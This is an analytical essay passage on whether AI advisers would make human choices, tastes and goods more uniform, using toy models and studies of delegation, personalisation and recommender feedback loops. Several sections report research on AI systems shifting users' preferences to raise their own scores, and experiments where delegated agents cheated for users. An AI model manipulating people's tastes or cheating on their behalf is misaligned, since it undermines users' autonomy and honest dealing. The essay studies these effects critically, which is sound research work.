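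A superintelligence would give much better advice, but people might not follow it much more often. Choi and colleagues cite research in which people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's, and how well informed the algorithm was had only a weak effect on how much weight they gave it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that people may reject an algorithm after seeing it make errors, but may also follow advice more closely when they believe it came from an algorithm. Justifications can also matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. A superintelligence would make few errors and could justify its advice well, so people would lack some of the usual reasons to distrust it.

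People might delegate heavily to an AI more readily by accepting defaults and approving its proposals than by obeying it. Choi and colleagues report that people resist algorithms less when they keep some control over the final decision, and that savers tend to stay with whatever retirement plan they get by default. But that control may be slight. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that a person supervising an AI under time pressure can end up approving whatever it proposes.

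### What models of delegation predict

Evolutionary models treat delegation as a habit that people copy from those who do well. In a simple version, x is the share of people who delegate and G is how much better they do than everyone else:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)G

Delegation spreads while G is positive, so the outcome depends on how G changes as more people delegate. If refusing puts people at a greater disadvantage as delegation spreads, as in the competition story, there may be a tipping point. With G = 3x − 1, for example, where x is the share of people who delegate, delegation dies out if it starts below a third and spreads to everyone if it starts above a third. If delegation becomes less rewarding as it spreads, it stalls. With G = 2 − 4x, it settles at half the population.

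*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* reviews richer models and the experiments behind them, many of which use a game where a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups succeed more often when players choose a preset agent or program one to play for them, probably because an agent sticks to its plan when a person might react emotionally to the other players. In a simulated population where people could delegate or play for themselves, choosing a preset agent did best in the long run. These agents were no cleverer than people, so delegating can help even when the AI doesn't give better advice.

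The review also gives reasons why delegation might stall. The players in these games ended up with very unequal gains, and most said they would rather play for themselves. People also cooperated less with autonomous agents than with other people, and were keen to exploit the agents. In other experiments, delegation made people more dishonest, and they preferred agents that would cheat for them without being told to. A superintelligence might be hard to exploit, but if it does what people ask, some people will still use it to cheat. If that made others distrust AI agents, delegation could spread more slowly.

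### Reasons to keep deciding

Many people enjoy making decisions, as the players who wanted their own turn suggest. Someone who plans a garden for pleasure gains little from being handed a perfect plan. People might therefore delegate their insurance and tax returns but still plan their own gardens. This could protect some of the experimenters who keep a society varied, but only if they don't depend on people who delegate. For example, someone who ignores the AI and wants to build the first motel may still need a loan from a bank that follows the AI's advice.

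People might also refuse advice on matters close to their identity, such as whom to love, though the evidence for this is weak so far. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 70.5 per cent of people who discussed relationships said they followed the advice, compared with 73 per cent for health and 64.8 per cent for careers. But people may readily follow advice on how to raise a difficult subject with a husband and still reject advice to leave him.

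A more serious objection is that people can choose their own goals and delegate only how to reach them. A woman who wants to live by the sea can let an AI find the house and arrange the mortgage, and still live very differently from someone who wants to live in the mountains. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a similar arrangement in a voting model, where artificial delegates learn how each person votes and stand in for those who are absent. The results matched what full turnout would have produced, and minorities got what they wanted more regularly.

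The pension experiment suggests that means and ends are hard to separate. How much risk to take is largely a matter of taste, while getting the best return for a given risk is a matter of skill. Choi and colleagues found that the advice changed how much risk people took but made no detectable difference to their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. So participants partly adopted the AI's answer to the question that depended most on their own preferences. They may not have noticed, because the advice was a list of percentages with no mention of what they wanted from life. Even delegating only means can make lives more alike, because so much of daily life consists of means, such as recipes, routes and furniture.

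### Delegation that people can take back

Delegation is revocable if people can realistically withdraw it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how much influence people have now from the chance that they will keep or regain it. A country might let AI run nearly everything, leaving its people little day-to-day influence. But if it kept trained staff and voted every year on whether to continue, they would have a high chance of regaining it. Conversely, a parliament could keep the legal right to dismiss the AI but have no realistic way to use it, because everyone who knew how to run the power grid had long since retired.

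Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible". Competition helps to explain why. A firm that goes back to human planners will lose business to rivals that don't, so firms may be able to go back only if they all do it together. Governments could organise this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the firms that profit from AI would have growing power over governments.

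If following the same adviser makes people alike, it does so for as long as they follow it, even if they could stop. Irrevocable delegation matters only for the further claim that society could never recover its variety.

People could all keep delegating decisions to an AI even if they would all rather live in a more varied society. Someone who stops following the AI gives up good advice and adds almost nothing to the variety of a society of millions. So the fact that people can stop and choose not to doesn't show that they prefer the result. The argument needs only delegation that anyone can end but hardly anyone has a reason to end alone.

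## Whether one adviser would give everyone the same advice

Premise 2 is that a superintelligence will steer different people towards similar behaviour. The simple argument for this is that usually only one action scores highest on a given objective, so an optimiser with one objective should give the same advice to everyone who consults it.

A single objective gives everyone the same answer only when their tastes and circumstances don't affect which answer is best. A competent adviser will send two households to the same electricity supplier if both want the cheapest tariff and use the same amount of electricity at the same hours. But "find this person the dinner they will enjoy most" is also a single objective, and it leads to a hot curry for one person and plain rice for another. Personalisation is therefore the main objection to premise 2, and its strength depends on how well the AI knows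 the people it advises.

### An adviser with imperfect knowledge

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how the AI's knowledge affects variety. It assumes that advice never changes anyone's tastes. Suppose an AI sets the temperature in every home and nobody touches the thermostat. People's ideal temperatures average 20 °C, and their variance (the average squared distance from 20 °C) is T. If T is 4, a typical person's ideal is about 2 degrees from the average.

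1. The AI gets a reading of each person's taste from what they say and do. The reading is the true taste plus an error. The errors average zero, have variance E and are unrelated to the tastes, so the readings vary by T + E.
2. The AI wants to minimise the expected squared error, meaning the average squared gap between its recommendation and the person's ideal. An unusually high reading probably owes something to an upward error, so the AI should move it towards the average.
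3. If tastes and errors both follow a bell curve, the best rule is: recommendation = average + T/(T + E) × (reading − average).
4. The rule multiplies every distance from the average by T/(T + E), so it multiplies the variance by the square of that. The recommendations therefore vary by T × T/(T + E).

| Error variance E | A reading of 24 °C leads to | Variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 °C | 100% |
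| One ninth of T | 23.6 °C | 90% |
| Equal to T | 22 °C | 50% |
| Nine times T | 20.4 °C | 10% |

A better-informed adviser therefore homogenises people less. The lost variance, TE/(T + E), equals the expected squared error of the recommendations, so in this model the AI makes people alike only to the extent that its recommendations are wrong. A superintelligence would presumably know its users better than today's chatbots do, so by this reasoning it should homogenise them less.

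Nobody in the model has a selfish reason to want more varied advice. If the AI passed on its raw readings, the temperatures would have variance T + E, more than the variance of people's tastes, but with E equal to T the expected squared error would double. Drawing at random from the temperatures each person might plausibly prefer would restore the full variance T, but would also double the expected squared error.

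*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) uses the same weighted average but lets users decide how much to tell the AI. The model is meant for tasks like writing, which people could do themselves, and it assumes that explaining what they want takes effort. People with common tastes accept the default without explaining anything. People with rarer tastes explain what they want, and those with the rarest work without the AI. People with moderately unusual tastes end up furthest from what they wanted, because their tastes are just close enough to the average that explaining them isn't worth the effort.

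Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, the results vary less than people's tastes do, but the gap closes as the effort of explaining what they want falls to zero. A superintelligence that could understand someone from a few words would reduce that effort. In their model, the most unusual people, who might keep a society inventive, stay different because they can still do the work alone. If people lose that skill, as the competition story predicts, more of them will settle for something closer to the default.

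### How well present AI knows people

Today's systems seem far from the top row of the table. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", language models that try to answer as a particular person would. They gave each twin its human's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both new questions in 19 studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. Across people, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with their humans' answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

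In the heating model, the share of variance that remains is the square of this correlation, so an adviser that knew people's tastes this poorly and followed the best rule would keep only 4 per cent of it. That figure is probably too low for consumer advice, because many of the questions were about attitudes and intentions, and a shopping assistant can also learn from what people buy.

It is less clear how much a superintelligence would improve on this. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, sex and religion, reached a correlation of 0.145, so hundreds of further answers added little. The models may have used the answers poorly, a problem that greater intelligence would fix. Or the answers may have contained little relevant to the new questions, in which case a superintelligence would have to observe people more closely to do much better.

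Personalisation can still make a difference with the information available now. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to choose between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed. A generic version chose more popular pages than random picks from the same pairs, which made people's selections less distinctive. A version that was given each user's age, gender, some of the other pages they followed and a summary of their posts did this too, but the effect was less than half as large.

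In Matz and colleagues' second study, 348 people picked films, books or podcasts from lists of 150. The generic agent again chose much more popular titles than people chose for themselves. But the personalised agent, which had a summary of each person's ChatGPT history, chose less popular titles than they did, which is the opposite of what the heating model predicts. The agent may have taken its limited information too literally, like an adviser that passes on raw readings, or people may have stuck to titles they recognised. The personalised agent preserved differences between people, but in both studies it narrowed each person's own selection more than the generic agent did. The researchers measure distinctiveness by how unpopular the chosen items are, which doesn't directly show how much two people's lists overlap.

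Simulated writing gives a similar result. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), 100 simulated authors write with the help of a model that learns partly from everyone and partly from each author. Shifting the model's learning from everyone toward the individual author triples the diversity left after 200 rounds, from about 0.057 to 0.171.

### Variety that comes from mistakes

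People who choose for themselves often miss what would suit them best. Someone who can't work the thermostat may spend the winter at 17 °C and hate it. Suppose for now that such mistakes are unrelated to people's tastes. If tastes have variance T and mistakes have variance M, people's choices have variance T + M. When an AI that knows everyone's tastes perfectly chooses for them, the variance falls to T. The population becomes less diverse even though everyone gets exactly the temperature they like.

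With T at 4 and M at 2, the variance falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and nobody loses anything they wanted. If the AI is slightly imperfect, with E at one ninth of T, the variance falls to 3.6. Of that total drop of 2.4, 2 comes from removing people's own errors and 0.4 from the AI knowing people incompletely. Measuring the temperatures would not be enough to tell these two effects apart. A researcher would also need to know what people think of the result.

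People are inconsistent enough for M to matter, at least when they fill in surveys. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier test in which the twins' answers were 72 per cent accurate, which was 88 per cent of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again. People's second answers therefore predicted their first with only about 82 per cent accuracy. This is weak evidence about how often people choose badly in life, because some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons, and a careless survey answer does less harm than a bad choice of house.

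Removing mistakes can also make people less alike. Suppose that everyone copies their neighbours by setting the heating halfway between their own ideal and the average. The variance of their ideal temperatures is still 4, but the variance of the actual temperatures is only 1, so perfect advice would quadruple it. Similarly, a teenager who would love fencing might play football because it is the only sport they have heard of. Good advice can therefore narrow or widen the range of what people do, depending on whether their mistakes are random or keep them close to what most people do.

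### Crowded roads

Even people with identical tastes sometimes need different advice. Suppose 100 drivers can take either of two identical roads, and a road with n drivers on it takes 10 + 0.2n minutes. If they split evenly, everyone takes 20 minutes. If an AI sends them all down one road, they take 30 minutes, and a driver who ignored the advice could take the empty road and arrive in just over 10. An AI that is good at reducing travel times must therefore send drivers down different roads. The same is true of anything scarce, including flats, restaurant tables and jobs. Advising every school leaver to become a dentist would be a mistake even if they would all enjoy the work, because there wouldn't be enough jobs for them.

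Scarcity guarantees a range of behaviour but not lasting differences between people. The AI could have each driver alternate between the roads, and all the drivers would then have the same habits, like the diners who rotate among all ten restaurants.

It also matters whether one system plans for everybody or many copies each advise one client. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested the second arrangement in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Fifty agents, all running on the language model GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two identical roads for their commute on each of 60 simulated days. The trip took about 20 minutes on a nearly empty road, 60 if the agents split evenly, and 100 if they all took the same road. The agents could not communicate. Each had a record of its last five trips, and the researchers told it to consider how other drivers might react.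 They varied only the daily traffic broadcast.

| Daily broadcast | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

With the warning, about 96 per cent of the agents used the same road. They avoided the quieter road, apparently because they predicted that everyone else would take it. An agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The researchers continued these runs to day 100, and none recovered.

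People did much better than the agents. Ezaki and colleagues put 240 people in groups of 20 and gave some groups yesterday's times and others the tip and warning. Trips averaged about 62 minutes in both cases. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, whereas nearly all the agents avoided it. The researchers think these differences may have kept the roads balanced, though the experiment doesn't prove that.

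They then mixed people and agents in groups of 20. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents kept avoiding the quieter road and the people learned to take it. People's trips averaged 44 minutes, while agents' trips averaged 80. With 5 agents and 15 people, both averaged about 61 minutes. If people who delegated had to bear their agents' delays, delegation would become less attractive as it spread, and some people would go back to choosing their own route.

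Letting models reason before answering didn't reliably solve the problem. When the researchers turned on the model's reasoning, the warning still lengthened trips, but only to between 70 and 75 minutes. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road even without the warning at its default reasoning setting. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash were also more likely to avoid the quieter road after the warning, but they never got stuck, and it lengthened their trips by only 3 to 5 minutes.

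Similar agents generally seem to find it hard to choose differently from one another. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter or a city. When they rewarded answers that differed from another player's, two people matched 3.5 per cent of the time and two copies of a model matched 27 per cent of the time. The models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure, but they tended to pick the same obscure thing. They matched less often when the researchers had them write a long list of valid answers and choose from it at random.

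These experiments show that advice can lead people to make the same choice even when each recommendation looks sensible, but they don't show that a superintelligence would cause this. A single planner that kept track of its recommendations could send every second driver the other way. If privacy rules kept its conversations separate, it could toss a coin for each client. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that independent coin tosses among 50 drivers would give an average trip of 60.8 minutes. Giving people different messages can also help. In groups of 20 agents, the average trip was 65 minutes when 5 got the tip and warning and the other 15 got yesterday's times, compared with 71 minutes when everyone got the times.

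### Where the objection stops

Personalisation protects variety only if the AI aims to give each person what that person wants. It may instead serve a government or the company that owns it. If a health ministry tells it to minimise sick days, it may recommend lentils to nearly everyone, including people it knows love pastries. It would still make exceptions for allergies, but not for tastes. Ishizaki and Sugiyama imagine owners who set society's values but let ordinary people compete with one another within rules that protect the owners. People in such a world could still differ a good deal in small things.

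A developer could also influence people without meaning to. If the AI in the heating model overestimates the average taste by 1 degree, its recommendations rise by E/(T + E) degrees on average, which is half a degree when E equals T and a tenth when E is one ninth of T. This error moves everyone in the same direction without making them more alike. Castro and colleagues find that a small slant like this barely changes users' average satisfaction, because it helps nearly half of them, so it could easily go unnoticed.

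Leaving unusual people out of the training data reduces variety more, because the AI then underestimates how much tastes vary and pulls its recommendations harder towards the average. When E equals T, an AI whose estimate of the variance of tastes is half the true figure will keep about 22 per cent of the true variance instead of 50 per cent.

Some goods are more useful when other people use them too, so the best advice about them can be the same for everyone, even if the AI knows each person's tastes perfectly. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer one messaging app and 40 prefer another. Each person gets 10 points for using the app they prefer, plus 0.2 points for every person on the app they use, including themselves. If everyone uses the app they prefer, the majority get 22 points each and the minority 18. If everyone uses the majority's app, the majority get 30 and the minority 20. Everyone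 gains, so an AI that maximises their points will put them all on one app. Present models seem well suited to coordinating in this way. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded matching answers, copies of a model matched 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people.

However, people often converge on such goods without any AI, as they did on clockwise clocks. A superintelligence might even reverse this convergence by making the two apps exchange messages. Everyone could then use the app they prefer and still reach all 100 people, which is worth 30 points to each of them. Similarly, good translation could remove one of the main reasons people abandon small languages.

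The objection is weakest where people form their tastes by choosing. The heating model holds tastes fixed, but people who live at 22 °C for a year may come to like it. Suppose each person's ideal temperature becomes whatever the AI last recommended, and the variance of the AI's errors stays at 4. The variance of the recommendations then falls from 2 in the first year to about 0.67 in the second and 0.1 in the third. If the AI made no errors, the variance of the recommendations would stay at 4. So even when tastes adapt, an AI that knows people's tastes well preserves variety, as long as it isn't trying to change what they want.

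The AI's picture of people can narrow in a similar way even if their tastes stay the same. Castro and colleagues consider a series of AIs, each trained on work that people produced with the previous one. All the results eventually become identical if everyone uses the AI, the effort of explaining oneself to it stays the same, and all tastes lie within some fixed distance of the average. This can't happen if people can work without the AI, because the most unusual users leave and their work puts variety back into the training data. Variety can also return if the effort of explaining oneself falls fast enough.

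Sometimes the person being advised has no settled taste yet. A child who has never played an instrument might come to love the piano, the cello or the drums equally, depending on which one she starts with. All three then score the same on the AI's objective, so its advice depends on how it breaks ties. If it always breaks them the same way, a whole generation could grow up playing the piano, all of them content and well advised. Choosing at random among the three would keep the variety without making any child worse off, but the objective doesn't favour random choice unless someone includes variety in it.

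## Whether an optimiser would make people easier to predict

An adviser can do better by learning more about people's tastes or, if those tastes can change, by changing them. For someone who lives in a city and hates crowds, an AI could either find quiet streets or get them to like crowds. Researchers say that a system has an incentive to do whatever would raise its score, whether or not anyone intended that. Premise 2 could therefore come true because an optimiser scores higher when the people it serves are simpler or more alike.

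### Why an AI might simplify social life

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, make this argument about AI that is truthful, doesn't seek power and tries to do what people intend. It has roughly five steps:

1. An AI that serves people's intentions looks for actions that people will approve of.
2. What people intend and approve of depends partly on their surroundings, which include the AI.
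3. Working out how an action will affect many people in the long run takes a lot of computation, and it takes less if people's goals are simpler.
4. Social life may be harder to model than physical or biological systems, and people's social habits are easier to change than their need for food and sleep.
5. An AI that works on human problems may therefore learn to simplify social life, for example by reducing relationships to the minimum that people will accept.

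Step 1 is a definition. Mitelut and colleagues support step 2 with research in psychology and neuroscience suggesting that people feel in control when events match their expectations, even if someone else shaped their goals. The first half of step 3 is plausible, but it doesn't follow that an AI would change people to save computation. It could use a rougher model of them instead, which is probably much easier. Steps 4 and 5 are conjecture. In the passage about social life, Mitelut and colleagues call such a strategy only "possible", although elsewhere they treat the corruption of human goals as a necessary result of optimisation.

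The paper's simulations test a narrower claim. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. When only random outside influences change how much the person values each option, they keep choosing all four. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends whichever option it expects the person to value most. Each recommendation raises the person's value for that option by 1/200 of the size of the random influence, and the person ends up choosing only one option. The effect is milder when the AI never updates its first estimate of the person's values, and a hard limit on how far the AI can shift those values prevents the narrowing to one option.

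A tiny push can matter this much because it is always in the same direction. Ten thousand random steps of size 1 typically move a value about 100 from its start, because most of them cancel out, whereas ten thousand pushes of size 1/200 in one direction move it 50.

But the simulation doesn't reward the AI for making the person simpler, and the person has no lasting taste that pulls them back. It also leaves out social life, because it includes only one person. The simulation supports the idea that repeated advice can narrow someone's choices, which could happen even if steps 3 to 5 were false. The simulated person also got more reward than before, because they had come to value the remaining option more. Whether tastes formed this way deserve respect is a separate, moral question.

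### Predictable people can still be different

A man who eats sardines at six every evening is predictable, but he may be nothing like his neighbours. An AI that keeps a detailed record of each person could make them all predictable by strengthening their separate habits. This would reduce the variety in each person's behaviour but not the differences between people. Making people alike mainly helps an AI that has little data on each person and has to predict from the average.

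In the heating model, the expected squared error of the AI's recommendations is TE/(T + E), where T is the variance of people's tastes and E is the error variance of the AI's readings of those tastes. If the AI made people's tastes more alike, reducing T from 4 to 3, the expected squared error would fall from 2 to about 1.71 when E is 4, but only from 0.40 to about 0.39 when E is 4/9. An AI that read everyone's tastes perfectly would gain nothing from making them more alike. So this incentive is weakest for a superintelligence that knows people well, which counts against step 3.

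An AI with perfect knowledge would still have a different incentive to change people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. If a factory makes one style of shoe cheaply and a cobbler makes the rest by hand, an AI could satisfy more people by getting them to like the factory's style. But this incentive doesn't always make people more alike. If twenty people want the only four flats that overlook a park, the AI could satisfy more of them by getting sixteen to want something else.

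### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

The best-known version of the incentive argument concerns recommender systems that firms reward for clicks. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) adds that a recommender can also benefit from changing users' tastes when there is more content for some tastes than for others, or when strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. In the paper's simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' tastes to a single point. A recommender that served only users' current desires did so to a lesser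 degree.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much of this manipulation happens in practice. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs of it in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. His measure, Barrier-to-Exit, is roughly how much rating activity it takes for a reader to go from unusually high interest in a category, such as thrillers, to unusually low interest. Barrier-to-Exit rose by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent in total, among roughly 50,000 very active users.

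Rystrøm says this is no "smoking gun". Amazon's recommender probably learns mostly from purchases and browsing, which he couldn't see, and he had few observations from the early years. The measure also covers only people whose tastes changed, so it leaves out anyone whose tastes the recommendations kept from changing. He describes an earlier study of the non-commercial film site MovieLens that suggests the opposite effect. The films users saw became slightly less diverse over time, but diversity fell less for users who followed the recommendations than for those who didn't.

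In a large randomised experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. People were still more engaged after it ended, because the recommender had learned from the behaviour the campaign produced. This is good evidence that a recommender can make a brief influence last, but weaker evidence that tastes changed, since the campaign may have revealed interests people already had. The experiment measured engagement, which can rise without people becoming more predictable.

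Recommenders have an incentive to make people more predictable wherever firms reward long-term engagement, but the evidence that they have done so is weak. A recommender can also change users' tastes without such an incentive. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that many algorithms assume tastes never change, so any effect they have on tastes is an unintended side effect.

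### A loop over three rounds

Side effects can accumulate if the AI then learns from the people it has influenced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three people want to spend 0, 8 and 16 evenings a month with friends. An AI recommends 4 evenings to everyone, because its training data came mostly from people who stay at home. In each round, everyone's taste moves halfway to the recommendation, and developers then retrain the AI to recommend the new average.

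| | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes change, AI retrained | 2, 6, 10 | 4, 6, 8 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Tastes change, AI never retrained | 2, 6, 10 | 3, 5, 7 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 |
| Tastes fixed, AI retrained | 2, 6, 10 | 3, 7, 11 | 3.5, 7.5, 11.5 |

In the first row, the gap between the most and least sociable person shrinks from 16 evenings to 2. People become much easier to predict, although nobody rewarded the AI for that. The AI's original bias also persists, so the average settles at 6 evenings instead of 8.

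In the second row, the gap shrinks just as fast without retraining, so retraining isn't what makes people alike. It only changes where they end up. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* proves a similar result for writing style. When all authors conform to the same degree, retraining moves the shared norm but doesn't change the differences between authors.

In the third row, people keep their original tastes but split the difference between the number of evenings they want and the number the AI recommends. The gap falls to 8 and stays there, and the average climbs back towards 8. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether advice changes people's tastes or only their behaviour.

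### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this kind of loop already exists between people and language models. Models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back, and later models learn from the result. Qiu and colleagues think this entrenches existing beliefs until the alternatives fade.

Their formal model has one AI and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity:

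1. Each person takes noisy measurements, combines them with the AI's last answer and tells the AI the result.
2. The AI combines everyone's answers, giving each one a weight of λ₁, and announces its own.
3. Each person gives the AI's answer a weight of λ₂ and treats it as independent evidence. But it already includes what they told the AI, so they count their own evidence twice.

Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, old evidence gradually loses its influence and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the earliest evidence gains weight faster than new evidence arrives, and everyone becomes confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens whenever λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed about 0.1. However, Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows.

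People end up agreeing on both sides of this threshold, because there is only one right answer and enough measurements will reveal it. The threshold determines whether what they agree on is true. A superintelligence should be able to avoid the mistake by tracking which evidence it has already counted and telling people that its answer includes their own views. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about today's AI than about a good adviser.

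Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. The agents were a hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano with opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. In one case they began in two camps, with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds nearly all were at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

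Simple averaging would have left that group near the middle, so the shift probably came partly from how this model summarises or revises opinions. The researchers also told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, whereas people would have experiences and friends outside the loop.

### The test on real conversations

The third part of the paper uses WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted about 5.4 million concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broad clusters near the top. Their main tests cover the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

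To measure diversity, they draw two concepts at random from people's messages and find the smallest cluster that contains both. If S is the number of concepts in the whole tree and s is the number in that cluster, then:

diversity = 1 − log(average of S/s) / log S

Suppose the tree has a million concepts. Diversity is 1 if every pair has only the whole tree in common, 0.5 if every pair shares a cluster of a thousand, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. Close pairs have a very large effect on the average. If one pair in a hundred is identical and the other 99 have only the whole tree in common, diversity falls to about 0.33. The score can therefore fall sharply because people repeat a few concepts more often, even if they discuss the same range of things as before.

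Qiu and colleagues checked whether the diversity trend bent downward when the website switched to a new version of GPT. On the main measure, it did after all three switches for which they had data. After the last GPT-3.5 switch, however, the other measures of value-laden concepts showed no clear fall, and one pointed upwards. Over the whole period, messages about values became less diverse in GPT-4 conversations but more diverse in GPT-3.5 conversations.

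They then followed the most active 1 per cent of users, controlling for factors such as language and conversation length. Updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The size of the effect is hard to judge because the main measure runs from 0 to 1, but the regression estimates the effect of each update as −106 on an unscaled version of it, which doesn't translate into a share of diversity lost.

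The bends have several other possible explanations. Something else may have changed at around the same time as an update, a weakness of the method that the paper acknowledges. People may have moved some kinds of task from one model to another, and those who found the chatbot less useful may have left. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes between a system that changes what its users want and one that changes who its users are. The analysis of individual users helps separate these two effects, but it does not address the possibility that a better version led the same people to bring it a narrower set of tasks.

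The messages also show what people asked about, which may differ from what they believed. Even if each new version did make its users more alike, a more opinionated model could have influenced them without learning from them. To establish a loop, researchers would need to show that the new version had learned its opinions from people the old version had influenced. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised trials.

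### Building AI that doesn't gain by changing people

Developers could remove the incentive. Carroll and colleagues penalise a recommender for moving tastes away from where they would have gone if its suggestions had been random. On their measure of unwanted influence, a recommender that served current desires did 40 per cent worse than the penalised one. A recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35 per cent worse than the one that served current desires. They trained the penalised recommender to do well on this measure, which gave it an advantage, but it still kept users engaged.

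The penalty would also discourage good changes, such as someone growing to love opera because an AI suggested it. Another option is to judge advice by what people wanted when they asked for it, so that the AI gets no credit for making the person who hates crowds enjoy them. But some people want help to change, for example to enjoy exercise. An AI would need to know their meta-preferences, meaning what they would like to want. A superintelligence that does what people ask could ask them, though its earlier advice may also influence their answers.

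The evenings example shows that an AI can still influence people after developers remove the incentive. Developers would also need to limit how far the AI can shift people's tastes, as Mitelut and colleagues did in their simulation, or fit its advice to each person. If the AI had recommended 0, 8 and 16 evenings to the three people respectively, nothing would have changed.

### Whether people would resist

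People get bored, so an AI designed to please them has to offer something new. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) offers weak support for this. It used language models as stand-ins for users, and they preferred lists with less familiar items in 61 to 73 per cent of cases when the recommender had a long record of a user's choices. When the record was short, they tended to prefer the familiar lists. A taste for novelty also doesn't necessarily keep people different, because an AI could offer a thousand bored people the same new sport.

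People can also follow the advice less often. In the simulations in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users who clicked on recommendations less and less stayed close to their original range of opinions, while the opinions of those who kept clicking at a steady rate came to match what the system recommended. This would protect people who notice that an AI is influencing them, but they have less reason to pull away when its advice keeps turning out well. People may also help preserve diversity by working alongside AI. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

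### Parents, schools and advertisers

Parents, schools and advertisers also shape what people want, and most people don't think this makes everyone the same. An AI's influence would differ from theirs mostly in degree. A national curriculum already reaches nearly every child in a country, and good teachers respond closely to each pupil, though an AI might do more of both. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that firms design commercial recommenders to serve the platform's interests. A superintelligence that serves its users would be better than an advertiser in that respect.

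The loss of independent influences could make a difference in kind. A child's parents, teachers and friends now push in different directions, and their influences partly cancel out, like the random ones in Mitelut and colleagues' simulation. If they all asked the same AI how to raise, teach or befriend the child, a small bias in its advice would reach the child through all of them. The child would also meet fewer people who live differently, and so have fewer chances to discover another way of life. Using several AIs with different biases would restore some of that independence, as long as the people around the child didn't all choose the same one.

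## Goods, buildings, farms and cities

Premise 3 says that goods, buildings and places will grow similar because they follow what people choose. Choices could affect the material world in three main ways:

- Makers save money when many customers accept the same design.
- Planners simplify what they manage so that they can measure it.
- Recommendations send customers to some places and products, and the others may close or go out of production.

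### The cost of another design

Before a firm can sell a new chair, it has to design it, test it and set up machines to make it. Suppose this costs £100,000, and each chair then costs £50 in materials and labour. The total cost per chair is £51 if 100,000 people buy one, but £150 if only 1,000 do. People with unusual tastes therefore have to pay much more or put up with a popular chair.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much variety is worth paying for. The tastes of N people lie evenly along a line of length L, and makers space m designs evenly along the same line. Each design costs F to develop. People lose t pounds for each unit of distance between their taste and the nearest design, and the average distance is L/(4m). Adding the cost of developing designs to the cost of chairs that don't quite suit people gives:

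total cost = mF + NtL/(4m)

This is lowest when:

m = ½ √(NtL/F)

With a million people, t at £40, L at 1 and F at £100,000, the best number of designs is 10. If delegation makes people's tastes more alike and halves L, the best number falls to 7, which is consistent with premise 3. But AI could also make new designs much cheaper, by drawing them and by running machines that switch between designs without new tools.

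| Cost of a new design | Designs, full range of tastes | Designs, half the range |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 10 | 7 |
| £1,000 | 100 | 71 |
| £10 | 1,000 | 707 |

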